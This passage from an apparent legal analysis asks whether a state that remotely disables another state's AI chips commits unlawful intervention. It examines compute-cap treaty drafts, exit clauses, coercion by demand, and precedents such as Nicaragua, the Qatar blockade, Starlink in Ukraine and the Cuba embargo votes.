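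By joining the treaty, B would consent to these powers in advance, so the non-intervention rule would not apply if the Council disabled B's chips under Article VII. A could argue the same about a Protective Action, but only if it had kept to the conditions in Article XII. The Enforcement case, in which B has given no consent, arises if A goes beyond those conditions, or if the treaty limits training but gives nobody the power to shut chips down.

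### The Enforcement case

A's defence is that B's programme exceeded the treaty limit, so B had no right to run it. To succeed, A must show that B had a binding obligation and breached it, that the obligation left B no choice about the activity A stopped, and that the shutdown went no further than the breach.

The obligation must be legal, not merely political. The US Congress had accused the Sandinistas of breaking promises they made to the Organization of American States in 1979, including one to hold free elections. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state can bind itself by agreement even on its own elections, but found that Nicaragua had made only a political pledge. By the same reasoning, if B's president announces at a summit that B will train no model using more than 10²⁴ operations, the announcement will not normally take training policy out of the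 reserved domain.

The Court added that even if Nicaragua's commitment had been binding, the United States could not have insisted on it, because Nicaragua had made it to the organisation, which alone had the power to monitor it. If A and B are both parties to the treaty, B probably owes the duty to A as well as to the others. But if the treaty leaves enforcement to a council, B can use the same reasoning to argue that A has taken over a job the parties gave to the council.

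A must also apply the training limit in force at the time. Under the draft, the director of the coalition's technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. B would have accepted this procedure when it joined, so it could lose the freedom to train a model of a given size through a decision it had no vote in.

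A large run would not by itself prove a breach, because the draft would allow exemptions above the limit for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The draft would also forbid B to "permit" an illegal run by a company, but failing to notice a run that the company hid is not the same as permitting it. Once B found out, it would have to report and halt the run. In the Enforcement case the programme is B's own, so B cannot plead ignorance.

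A could have good reason to act quickly. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would need about two years to reach the banned level. At the same efficiency, sixteen thousand would need about eighteen hours. When one party raises a concern, the draft would give the other 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, so B could finish the run before its answer was due. Even so, unless the treaty provides otherwise, A would have to show that B was actually in breach, not just that A reasonably believed it was.

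How much choice B keeps depends on the treaty's wording. Under Article IV, a party that discovers an illegal run must halt it and may resume only with approval. B then has no right to continue without approval, so stopping the run does not deprive it of a lawful choice. A treaty that required only "adequate safety measures" before large training runs would let B choose the measures, so A could not shut down a run merely because it preferred a different kind of test.

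A real shutdown would most likely go wrong by stopping more than the illegal activity. Suppose B has 50,000 AI chips and is using 10,000 of them for the illegal run. It uses the rest to read hospital scans, translate court documents and check tax returns. Disabling the 10,000 until the run ends would stop only what B had no right to do, but disabling all 50,000 would also stop services that B was free to provide. Even the draft treaty, which is very strict, would let countries go on running existing models on monitored chips. One unlawful programme does not make everything else on B's hardware unlawful, so the first element of the *Nicaragua* test is met again for the other 40,000 chips. It would also be met for the 10,000 if A kept them off for a year after B had cancelled the run and deleted the model.

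States have not settled whether coercion must be intentional, so A might answer that it did not target the hospitals. That answer is unconvincing if A knew what the other chips were doing and switched them off anyway.

Slowing the links between groups of chips could limit a shutdown to large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry the text that a finished model produces but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology, but it would require physical access to the data centre and continued monitoring there.

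That requirement is hard for a state acting from abroad to meet. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat restricting training and inference (the running of finished models) as separate capacities. They rate controls installed at the data centre, including kill switches and limits on links, as technically ready. They give their lowest readiness rating to controls built into chips or exercised through software, the ones A could use without sending anyone to B. The more remote A's method is, the less likely it is to stop the illegal run without also stopping the hospital scans.

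Switching off every chip in B would still be an intervention if A attached a lawful demand, such as "the chips will restart when B ends the run". A could argue that, in coercion by demand, the harm can fall on anything. But the shutdown would already have taken the hospitals and courts out of B's control, whatever A demanded. The scholarship behind this approach discusses a similar example, in which one state funds rebels in another and offers to stop if the other stops funding rebels on the first state's territory. The demand is lawful, but funding the rebels is still an intervention, and only the law of countermeasures could excuse it. A would also have to defend disabling the other 40,000 chips as a countermeasure.

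### The Exit case

B has left the treaty lawfully, and its chips stop working. The legal result depends heavily on the exit clause, which varies considerably between published drafts.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an ordinary withdrawal clause. A state could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty had jeopardised its supreme interests. It would have to explain those events in its notice, and the withdrawal would take effect six months later. Until then B still owes its duties, so if A stops an illegal run in the fourth month, the analysis is the same as in Enforcement. After the six months, B is again free to decide the size of its training runs. If A then disables the chips to punish B for leaving or to make it return, it acts on a matter within that freedom. Whether A's act is also coercive is a separate question,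 especially if A only stopped issuing licences.

The notice period therefore determines how long A can rely on the treaty. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends four months because the fastest recent construction of a leading data centre took about that long. Members would then have time to respond if a country outside the treaty started building. Most notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements are longer. Finke also argues that states will want a realistic way out, since their views on AI's risks may change faster than their views on most other subjects.

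A may argue that B did not lawfully leave the treaty. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, suspended the notice a day before it took effect, and declared in January 2003 that only one day of the notice period remained. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. If B's withdrawal was invalid, its obligations continue and the Enforcement case applies again. But a clause that lets a state leave "if it decides" that its supreme interests are in danger leaves most of that judgement to B. A would therefore do better to challenge a missing or late notice than to challenge B's reasons.

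If the treaty has no exit clause, B is in a weaker position. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to such a treaty cannot withdraw unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Article 62 also lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke suggests Article 62 might apply if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. That seems doubtful, because anyone negotiating such a treaty would foresee this danger.

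Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. Article XV of their draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or permanently disable every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could find in earlier treaties. If B left with its large clusters still running, it would have failed to perform a duty that fell due while it was a member, and under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal would not cancel that duty. A could then disable those clusters and make a fairly strong argument that it was only completing what B had promised to do.

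B's position is different if it surrendered its old clusters, left the treaty, and later built new ones. Article XV adds that a former member "remains subject to Protective Actions" if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence. A would read this as consent that continues after membership ends, which a treaty can provide for. B would reply that the clause does not forbid it to train anything once it has left. Even on A's reading, the clause would cover only a shutdown meant to stop work towards superintelligence, so A could not rely on it to disable a weather model in order to deter withdrawal from the treaty.

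Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, which it conducted after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council imposed those sanctions under its power to bind every member of the United Nations, so they are a poor precedent for a single state acting on its own.

The commentary also describes stronger barriers that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or all new chips could need continuing licences from several countries, which would stop issuing them to a state that left the treaty. If the treaty expressly ended licences on withdrawal, B would have agreed to that consequence. But if the treaty set up licensing only to check compliance, B could argue that it never agreed to lose its licences as a penalty for leaving.

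Under the draft, Protective Actions could also target countries that never joined. A treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent, so a non-member's training policy stays in its reserved domain. The draft also relies on the right of self-defence, but the court held in *Nicaragua* that supplying arms to rebels was not an armed attack, and it is hard to see how training a model could be one.

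### Duties that already bind states

No treaty in force in December 2026 appears to limit how large a model a state may train or how much computing power it may hold. In July, Finke still treated such limits as proposals. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but only to identify models whose developers have extra duties such as testing and reporting.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the nearest thing to a general AI treaty. CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe’s AI Framework Convention* (2025) describes it as the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights, and counts eighteen signatories as of that December. Its terms require five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, before it enters into force. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council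 of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, with entries up to mid-June, lists signatures but no ratifications for Canada, Israel and Japan.

The convention's status makes little difference to A, because the convention is about keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If B were a party and used AI to rig its courts, A could argue that B had no freedom to do so. The convention would not help A object to the size of a training run.

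Older treaties forbid certain purposes. A state that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop biological weapons, so a programme to train a model to design them would fall outside the reserved domain at any scale. A would have to prove that the programme had this purpose. Showing that the model could help a biologist do harm would not be enough, because many capable models could do that without being part of a weapons programme.

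A duty to prevent transboundary harm is the best candidate for filling the gap. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that damaged farms in the United States. The International Court of Justice has since treated prevention of such harm as a customary duty, notably in its 2010 judgment on pulp mills beside the river between Argentina and Uruguay. The duty requires due diligence, meaning reasonable care to prevent significant harm to other states, so a state can meet it even if harm occurs.

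A could make a serious argument from this. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts statements of international law, covered a low probability of disastrous harm in its 2001 articles on prevention. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task. If B ignored a risk of that size, A could say that B was breaking an existing duty and not merely making an unpopular choice.

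The argument has gaps. The Commission limited its articles to harm through "physical consequences", with factories and dams in mind, and nobody has established that the duty extends to a model whose harm would come through what people or software did with it. The duty also leaves B a wide choice of precautions. A might be entitled to a risk assessment, a warning and consultations, but it could demand an end to the run only if no lesser precaution would be enough. What counts as reasonable care also depends partly on what other states do. If A allows its own companies to train models of the same size, it will struggle to argue that B is careless for doing so.

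For now, the Enforcement case is mostly hypothetical. If A disabled a large civilian training programme in B today, A probably could not point to any duty that the programme broke.

### Who decides that B is in breach

This approach leaves A to judge B's conduct before acting, and A will usually be the richer state with the chip industry. The obvious danger is that powerful governments will claim to find treaty violations wherever they dislike a rival's programme.

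A acts at its own risk. If a court later finds that B was within the limit, or that the treaty allowed B to choose, then the matter was always in B's reserved domain, and A's good faith does not change that. A state that takes countermeasures runs the same risk. Other rules also still bind A. If the shutdown violated B's territorial sovereignty, a trade agreement or the human rights of patients who lost treatment, A would have to justify it as a countermeasure.

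These replies are legally sound, but they would protect B less than they appear to. Many states do not accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over such disputes, and a judgment years later would not restore a lost training programme. A state may also avoid having to justify a shutdown by keeping its role secret. One of the precedents Scher and colleagues list is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges. Neither government has publicly claimed the operation, so neither has had to say which duty Iran had broken or why the sabotage was a lawful response.

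A treaty could reduce the danger by having someone other than A decide. The draft does this only in part. Anyone taking a Protective Action would have to publish the reasons for it and the conditions for stopping, and the Executive Council would review the action. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself if it had carried out the shutdown.

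## Threatening a shutdown to obtain a change of policy

When no treaty or other duty binds State B on a matter, State A may argue, complain and bargain, but may not coerce B. In coercion by demand, A tells B to do something, or to stop doing something, and threatens harm if B refuses. If B refuses, A might then carry out the threat. A demand alone is not coercive, because B can refuse it without being harmed. The threatened harm must also be serious enough, and lawyers disagree about whether threatening to do something A has a right to do, such as refusing to trade, can be coercive.

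### The demands on Qatar

On 5 June 2017, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar, which they accused of funding terrorism. They banned flights, disrupted trade and expelled Qatari nationals. Later that month they sent Qatar a thirteen-point list of demands through Kuwait, the mediator. The Los Angeles Times' *Will Qatar agree to Arab countries’ new list of demands?* (2017) set out each point. One gave Qatar ten days to agree, and another required compliance audits afterwards, monthly for the first year, quarterly for the second and annually for the next ten.

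Most of the other points concerned matters that Qatar was free to decide. Besides closing Al Jazeera and the Turkish base, Qatar was to close Iran's diplomatic missions, end contacts with the four states' political opponents, and align itself with its neighbours militarily, politically, socially and economically. The four could argue that Qatar had already promised some of this alignment in a 2014 agreement with Saudi Arabia, which the list of demands mentioned. That argument would depend on whether the agreement was binding and what it said.

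Other points fell outside Qatar's reserved domain if the accusations behind them, which Qatar denied, were true. No state is free to interfere coercively in its neighbours' affairs, and a state that causes loss by breaking international law has to pay for that loss.

Several points added to duties Qatar already had. Qatar had to stop funding terrorists, but the list extended this to anyone the four governments or the United States had designated, and required Qatar to accept all future updates to the four states' own terror list. It required Qatar's trade with Iran to comply with American as well as international sanctions, although only Security Council sanctions bind Qatar. It also required Qatar to revoke citizenships that breached the four countries' laws, but nationality is still largely for each state to decide, as it was when Britain and France disputed nationality in Tunis and Morocco.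 On these points, the four could lawfully press Qatar only to meet its existing duties.

The list would become "invalid" after ten days, and it specified no other consequence if Qatar refused. The threat came from the measures already in force, which had begun more than two weeks before the list arrived and which Qatar had every reason to expect would continue. A state can therefore inflict the harm first and make its demands later. If A disabled B's chips on Monday and sent its conditions on Friday, B could complain of coercion by demand only from Friday. For the days before that, B would have to argue that the shutdown was coercive without a demand.

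### Threats that fail

Suppose A threatens to disable B's chips unless B repeals a data protection law. B might repeal the law before any chips stop, or only afterwards. B might also keep the law, and A might then do nothing or disable the chips. Qatar did the equivalent of keeping the law and losing the chips. The four states that had cut ties with Qatar restored relations in January 2021, although it had never accepted their list of demands.

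The wording of the Friendly Relations Declaration suggests that coercion need not succeed to break the rule. The Declaration condemns "attempted threats" against a state's political, economic and cultural elements, and it forbids the use of measures "to coerce" another state, which refers to the measures' purpose, not their result. If coercion had to succeed, A would break the rule only in the two versions where B repeals the law.

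The facts of *Nicaragua* also count against a success requirement. In an April 1985 report to Congress, President Reagan said the United States wanted Nicaragua to stop supporting insurgents in neighbouring countries, shrink its armed forces, cut its military ties with Cuba and the Soviet bloc, and keep its promises on elections and human rights. The International Court of Justice noted elsewhere in the judgment that Nicaragua's policies had been "consistent" over the previous four years. The pressure had not worked, but the Court still found a prohibited intervention. The case is an imperfect precedent for failed threats, because arming and funding the contras also weakened Nicaragua's control over its own territory, regardless of what the United States demanded.

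Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, warned in an April 2023 speech (*DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference*) that requiring coercion to succeed could "disadvantage States that are better able to deflect or endure coercive acts" and reward states whose attempts failed. Under that requirement, the same act could be lawful against one country and unlawful against another, depending only on how well each had prepared.

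Her argument also applies to chips. A could send the same ultimatum to two countries. One has spent heavily on spare hardware from several makers, so it refuses. The other has no alternative and gives in. If coercion had to succeed to count as intervention, only the second country could say that A had intervened. The first would have lost its legal claim, and the right to take countermeasures, because it had protected itself.

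Krass was discussing cyber operations, and she presented the point as a question "for further exploration", not as the position of the United States. She also thought that coercion is clearest when a state has in fact been compelled to act. B could use her reasoning but could not cite the speech as American opinio juris.

The requirement of serious harm largely prevents a rule that covers failed threats from making much ordinary diplomacy unlawful. Governments bluster constantly, but the requirement excludes trivial threats whether or not they work. A failed threat also has modest legal consequences. A state owes reparation for the injury it causes, so if B refused and A did nothing, B could expect little more than a finding that A had broken the law.

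### Intent, knowledge and bluffs

Several governments say that coercion must be intentional. The Dutch government, for instance, says that the goal must be to change the target state's behaviour. Intent is rarely hard to prove in coercion by demand, because a government that attaches a threat to a demand plainly wants the target to comply.

A warning is different from a threat. If A tells B that a security certificate on its chips will expire in March and that nobody can extend it, A is warning B of a harm it does not control. If A could extend the certificate and says it will do so only if B changes its policy, A is threatening B.

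B must also know about the demand and the threat, since it cannot give in to a condition it has never heard. If A's ambassador is told to deliver an ultimatum but never does, B's decision is not yet under pressure. If the chips then stop without explanation, B can complain only that it has lost control of something.

A threat still counts as coercion if A never meant to carry it out, because A still intended it to make B comply. Suppose that Russia had massed troops on Ukraine's border in late 2021 only to frighten it, with no plan to invade, and that Ukraine had responded by giving up on joining NATO. Few people would say that Ukraine had made that choice freely.

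A could also bluff about its control over AI chips, for example by threatening to use a licence lock that does not exist. B would find it hard to rule out such a lock, because its engineers cannot easily inspect everything in a foreign chip and its firmware. The sensible test is whether B reasonably believed that A could stop the chips. If so, B was under real pressure. If B's engineers had examined the hardware thoroughly and found no lock, the threat was empty, unless A could do similar damage by ending software support.

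### The Demand case

In the Demand case, A threatens to disable B's chips unless B drops a rival supplier of AI hardware. B understands the threat but refuses, and A disables the chips. B is free to choose its supplier unless some duty, such as a Security Council embargo on the rival's home country, obliges it to stop buying. A cannot defend itself by arguing that B held out, or that A hoped B would give in before any chip stopped.

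A's ultimatum therefore has the full structure of coercion by demand, and A's only remaining defence is that disabling chips is the wrong kind of harm or is not severe enough. If that defence fails, A broke the rule when it delivered the ultimatum, not when the chips stopped. B could therefore protest at once and, if A would not withdraw the threat, take proportionate countermeasures while B's data centres were still running, such as suspending a trade concession it owed A.

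If B had instead given in and cancelled its order with the rival supplier, A would not have shut down the chips, and the episode would have looked to outsiders like an ordinary procurement decision. B's agreement to change suppliers, which A would cite in its defence, would not excuse the threat, because consent obtained by coercion is not valid. The rival supplier would have lost the most money, but it could not invoke the rule against intervention, which protects only states.

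A might defend the demand as a commercial term, arguing that the rival's engineers, working in the same data centre, could copy the design of A's chips. But A could have addressed that concern by asking B to keep the two suppliers' equipment in separate buildings. Demanding that B stop buying from the rival altogether goes well beyond protecting the chips, which suggests that A's aim was to change B's choice of supplier.

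### Dependence that nobody mentions

A government that relies on foreign chips may change its policy without being threatened. For example, B's ministers might quietly drop a tax on A's technology companies because they know that A could shut down the chips remotely. This kind of influence is probably more common than an ultimatum, and it is much harder for B to complain about.

European officials worry openly about such threats. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission wanted to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems (quoted in Chavez 2026, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*). The same month, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models after a reported flaw in one model's safeguards. Anthropic complied by disabling the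 models for everyone, and the administration later reversed the order.

The order was not coercion by demand, because the United States neither demanded anything of foreign governments nor threatened them. It did show what Washington could do, and European ministers may since have become more careful about offending it. But if a known ability were enough for coercion, every country with a dominant technology industry would be coercing its customers all the time, however well it behaved.

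*Nicaragua* is a rough comparison. The United States held military manoeuvres with Honduras near the Nicaraguan border, and Nicaragua said they were meant to intimidate it into accepting American political demands. The International Court of Justice accepted that the manoeuvres had taken place, but was not satisfied that they amounted to an unlawful threat of force, even though Nicaragua knew what the United States wanted. The Court was applying the ban on force, so the finding does not settle what counts as a threat under the non-intervention rule.

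A vague warning is harder to classify. Suppose a minister in A says that countries running on A's chips should remember who their friends are. In a speech to an industry conference, the remark contains no specific demand. If the minister says it to B's finance minister the night before B's parliament votes on a tax that A opposes, B can reasonably take it as both a demand and a threat. The minister's later denial would be weak evidence to the contrary. Russian officials denied that they were threatening Ukraine until the day of the 2022 invasion, but they had made their demands and put an army on the border.

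A may also promise to keep supplying chips as long as B behaves well. The Trump administration has told the United Arab Emirates that it will keep receiving American chips if it honours agreed security terms, and officials called the promise "ironclad" this spring, as Chavez reports. So far, those terms mostly serve to stop the technology from reaching others. Such a promise is an offer, because declining it would have left the Emirates without a benefit but no worse off than before.

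The International Court of Justice considered a similar condition in *Nicaragua*. The American law authorising aid to Nicaragua made the aid depend on the president's view of Nicaragua's conduct. The Court observed that Nicaragua must have known this, and it did not treat the end of the aid as a breach of the two countries' friendship treaty. This reasoning concerned the treaty rather than the non-intervention rule, but it suggests that a condition puts less pressure on a recipient that accepted it from the start.

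An offer turns into a threat when A adds a new condition to something that B already has. Suppose B bought its chips on the understanding that it would not resell them. A later says that it will also shut the chips down unless B votes with it at the United Nations. B now loses something by refusing, and the new condition has nothing to do with protecting the chips. Offline licensing would make such threats easy, because A could add a condition at every renewal.

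In an explicit ultimatum, A states what it wants and what will follow if B refuses, so no inference is needed. In less explicit cases, B has to prove that A made a demand, that A made a threat, and that A connected the two. For example, A may have a complaint about B's tax law and a separate reason to stop servicing old chips.

### What would prove a threat

The best evidence would be a written message, agreed minutes, or testimony from someone who was in the room. When weighing weaker material in *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice gave special weight to senior officials' statements against their own government's interests, and treated ministers' statements in support of their own side with great reserve. It gave little weight to hearsay. Press reports could support other evidence but could not normally prove a disputed fact, and the Court gave multiple reports from one source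 no more weight than the source itself.

A refusal to comment can also count as an admission. In October 1983, after rebel attacks on a Nicaraguan oil depot, a reporter asked President Reagan whether it was proper for the CIA to help plan such attacks. Reagan declined to discuss particular operations but defended a country's right to covert action. In that context, the Court read his answer as an admission that the United States "had something to do with" the attack on the port of Corinto.

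Chips would also leave technical evidence. Suppose the licences on B's chips normally last ninety days. In the week that B's parliament begins debating a law that A opposes, the issuer cuts them to seven days, then restores the old term once the bill fails. A court could reasonably infer that A meant the change as a warning if only B's licences were affected, but not if the issuer shortened every customer's licences that week because it had found a security flaw. B should therefore find out quickly what happened to other countries' chips. An order in which A's government told the issuer to prepare a shutdown and gave B's bill as the reason would be stronger proof than any pattern of dates.

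### Starlink and the minerals talks

In February 2025, reports emerged that American negotiators had used Ukraine's access to Starlink as leverage. Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, carries much of the Ukrainian army's communications and is essential to its drones. The Trump administration was pressing Ukraine for a share of its critical minerals, and President Zelenskyy had rejected a first proposal from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

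Three unnamed sources told Reuters that American officials then raised Ukraine's continued access to Starlink. According to the Reuters report, which Global News published as *U.S. threatened to cut Ukraine’s Starlink access over minerals*, the subject came up again on 20 February, when the US envoy Keith Kellogg met Zelenskyy. One source, who had been briefed on the talks, said Ukraine was told it faced an imminent shutoff if it did not reach a deal.

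Musk responded on 22 February that "Reuters is lying" (Tyshchenko, 2025, *Elon Musk denies that Americans blackmailed Ukraine by cutting off Starlink*), but offered no evidence, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Musk denies US threat to cut Starlink over Ukraine minerals deal*. On 9 March he wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off, then promised later that day never to do so or use it "as a bargaining chip". Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said that "no one has made any threats" about cutting Ukraine off. CTV News' *‘Say thank you’ Rubio tells Poland amid Ukraine Starlink spat*, another Reuters report, includes both men's statements. By then the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine and withdrawn some of its access to satellite imagery, so a threat to other support would have seemed plausible.

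If the source who described the Kellogg meeting was right, the talks had every element of coercion by demand. Ukraine is entitled to decide whether to give another country a share of its minerals. The Americans wanted the minerals as repayment for wartime aid, but Ukraine could have chosen to repay any debt in another form. It would also have received a specific threat tied to a specific demand. That threat would count even though Starlink stayed on. It would count even if Musk would have refused to carry it out, because Ukraine could not have known in February that he would refuse.

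The evidence for this is weak, however. Three people said that the subject came up, but only one described an ultimatum, and that person had apparently heard about it from others. If the officials only "raised" Starlink, they may have given a vague warning or been discussing who would pay for the service. Newspapers around the world repeated the story, but under the approach in *Nicaragua* their reports add nothing to what Reuters' sources said.

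The denials do not settle the matter either, because Rubio was defending his own government and Musk was both a prominent figure in the administration and the owner of the company. Musk's remark about the front line is good evidence of how much Ukraine depended on Starlink, but he was not speaking for the American negotiators and he attached no demand to it. The minerals agreement the two governments signed on 30 April 2025 does not prove a threat, since Ukraine had its own reasons for wanting American investment and goodwill. On the public record, a court could not find that the United States had coerced Ukraine, though minutes of the Kellogg meeting could change that.

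Ukraine still depends on Starlink. In July 2026, Zelenskyy asked President Trump to help persuade Musk to let Ukraine use it to guide strikes inside Russia, where Musk restricts the service. *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat* (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, 2026) reported that Trump made no commitment, and mentioned no threat to the existing service. If Trump had offered to help in return for a concession, he would have been bargaining over something Ukraine did not yet have, whereas a threat to cut the existing service would have put at risk coverage on which its army already relied.

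## Economic pressure, refused supply and disabled chips

In the Demand case, State A tells State B to drop a rival supplier of AI hardware or lose its chips. A can still argue in its defense that it sent no soldiers and paid no rebels. B's loss of computing power is largely economic, and governments constantly inflict economic losses on each other. Nicaragua complained of such losses in Nicaragua v. United States, the case that set the test for intervention, and the court rejected that part of its claim.

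### What Nicaragua complained of

The United States gave Nicaragua more than $100 million in economic aid between July 1979 and January 1981. It then suspended the aid, and ended it on 1 April 1981 after deciding that it could no longer certify that Nicaragua was not supporting terrorism abroad. Nicaragua's finance minister said the decision also affected loans already agreed, and put the cost at more than $36 million a year. Nicaragua also accused the United States of opposing or blocking loans to it at international development banks.

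In September 1983, President Reagan cut Nicaragua's quota for sugar exports to the United States by 90 per cent. Sugar sold under the quota earned higher prices than Nicaragua could expect from other buyers, and its finance minister estimated the loss at $15 million to $18 million. On 1 May 1985, Reagan declared that Nicaragua's policies were an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American national security and foreign policy. He banned all trade with Nicaragua, closed American ports to its ships and excluded its aircraft.

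Nicaragua called these measures an "indirect" form of intervention. Its counsel admitted that some of them were not unlawful in themselves, but argued that together they amounted to a systematic violation of the non-intervention rule. The International Court of Justice dismissed the argument in one sentence, without giving reasons, saying that it could see no breach of the rule in "such action on the economic plane as is here complained of". Its summary of the complaint also misdated the sugar cut to April 1981.

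The judges may have thought that economic measures can never coerce, that these were too mild to do so, or that aid and trade preferences are favours a state may withdraw. The most likely explanation is that governments had disagreed so openly about economic coercion, including while drafting General Assembly resolutions, that the Court saw no settled custom to apply. The Court is very unlikely to have meant to exclude economic measures altogether, because it had just relied on the Friendly Relations Declaration, which expressly names them among the means of coercion. Its words "as is here complained of" also suggest that it was ruling only on these particular measures.

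The International Court of Justice did hold, by twelve votes to three, that the embargo and the attacks on Nicaraguan territory breached Article XIX of the 1956 Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation between Nicaragua and the United States. The treaty allowed measures necessary to protect a party's essential security interests, but the Court rejected this defence. Nicaragua's policies had not changed for four years, and the Court saw no evidence that they had become a threat in May 1985, when the embargo began. A government that cut off chips in breach of a similar treaty could not defend itself merely by invoking security. It would have more discretion under the many treaties that allow measures the state itself "considers" necessary.

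The Court treated the aid and the sugar quota differently. It said that a state need not continue particular trade relations for longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it. This rule is more useful for refused supply than the unexplained sentence about intervention. If A has no agreement to supply B, it may normally stop selling chips to B without giving a reason.

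### Votes against sanctions

Developing countries have tried for decades to get the United Nations to condemn economic pressure. In November 2025, the General Assembly's Second Committee approved a text on unilateral economic measures "as a means of political and economic coercion against developing countries". The vote was 123 to 15, with 39 abstentions, according to a United Nations record. Iraq had sponsored it on behalf of China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries.

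Five months earlier, the Assembly had created an annual day against "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's usual term for sanctions that the Security Council has not ordered. The vote was 116 to 51, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*. The resolution urged states not to take unilateral economic measures contrary to international law. A government that imposes sanctions can agree with that and still say its own are lawful. Opposition also ranged from 15 votes to 51 within half a year, so neither tally reliably counts the governments that think sanctions are legal.

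The best-known votes concern the American embargo on Cuba. On 28 October 2026, the Assembly called for an end to it for the 34th time, by 130 votes to 17 with 25 abstentions. *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 59 states voted in favour in 1992, with 71 abstaining, and that support peaked at 191 votes in 2015 and 2017. Most of the fall came after 2024, when 187 states voted in favour and only the United States and Israel voted against, according to the United Nations. The vote in 2025 was 165 to 7.

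The resolution cites the principle of non-interference in internal affairs, so B could quote it. But much of the text is about the effects of national laws abroad. Xinhua's *UN votes overwhelmingly against U.S. embargo on Cuba* (2026) reports that the resolution objects to laws such as the Helms-Burton Act, a 1996 American statute, because their effects abroad undermine the sovereignty of "other states". The Act applies to foreign companies that do business in Cuba. A government might therefore support the resolution to protect its own hotel chains, without believing that the United States intervenes against Cuba by refusing to trade with it.

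Politics also affects the votes. Ukraine voted against the resolution in 2025, probably because of Cuba's ties to Russia rather than a legal view about embargoes. Support then fell by another 35 votes in 2026, although American pressure on Cuba had increased. Global Issues describes a severe energy crisis on the island, made worse by a US fuel embargo. Dozens of governments probably did not come to see the embargo as more lawful as it became harsher.

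In October 2026, China's ambassador made a clearer legal claim in a joint statement on behalf of 28 countries, including Russia, Egypt and Iran. He said that unilateral coercive measures are unlawful and interfere in other countries' internal affairs. He also criticised the growing use of tariffs as a tool of coercion, according to Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026).

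Some of these governments use economic pressure themselves. Egypt took part in the 2017 measures against Qatar. China has frozen the assets of the American arms makers Raytheon and Lockheed Martin and fined them for supplying weapons to Taiwan. China often describes its sanctions as countermeasures. This is at least consistent with its legal position, because a state needs to justify an act as a countermeasure only if the act would otherwise be unlawful.

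Costa Rica's position paper on cyber operations is more useful to B than a vote because it contains a government's own explanation of the law. Costa Rica says that coercion may occur when a state "exercises significant political or economic pressure on another State", that threats alone may breach the rule, and that coercion need not succeed. However, it does not explain what makes pressure significant, and in support it cites a 1981 General Assembly declaration that most Western governments voted against.

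### The practice of imposing sanctions

Governments that favour sanctions have kept imposing them throughout these debates. The American embargo on Cuba has lasted more than sixty years, and many states have sanctioned Russia since it seized Crimea in 2014. Western governments have generally opposed resolutions that describe economic pressure as unlawful intervention. In 2016, the United States abstained on the Cuba resolution for the first time, but its ambassador, Samantha Power, told the Assembly that the embargo complied with international law.

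In 2026 the United States argued mostly about the facts. Ambassador Mike Waltz said "there is no blockade" and pointed to more than $876 million in US exports to Cuba in the first eight months of the year. If he was right, the embargo is milder than Cuba says, but his figures do not show whether a complete embargo would be lawful.

In *Nicaragua*, the Court reasoned that a state which breaks a rule but pleads an exception helps to confirm the rule. Most governments that impose sanctions plead no exception and publish the measures as ordinary regulations or executive orders, which suggests that they think they need no excuse. This evidence is limited, because the United States has seldom set out a full legal defence of its sanctions, and a government may stay silent for other reasons. Western governments also object to economic pressure when they are its target, as the European Union did when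 it adopted an instrument for retaliating against economic coercion.

A still has the stronger argument. B would have to show that states accept a non-intervention rule covering ordinary economic pressure, and the states that use such pressure most have consistently rejected one. As the law stands, A probably does not intervene in B's affairs merely by refusing to trade with B in the hope of changing its policy, though it might if the refusal caused exceptionally severe harm. To win the Demand case without relying on severity, B has to explain why disabling its chips differs from an embargo.

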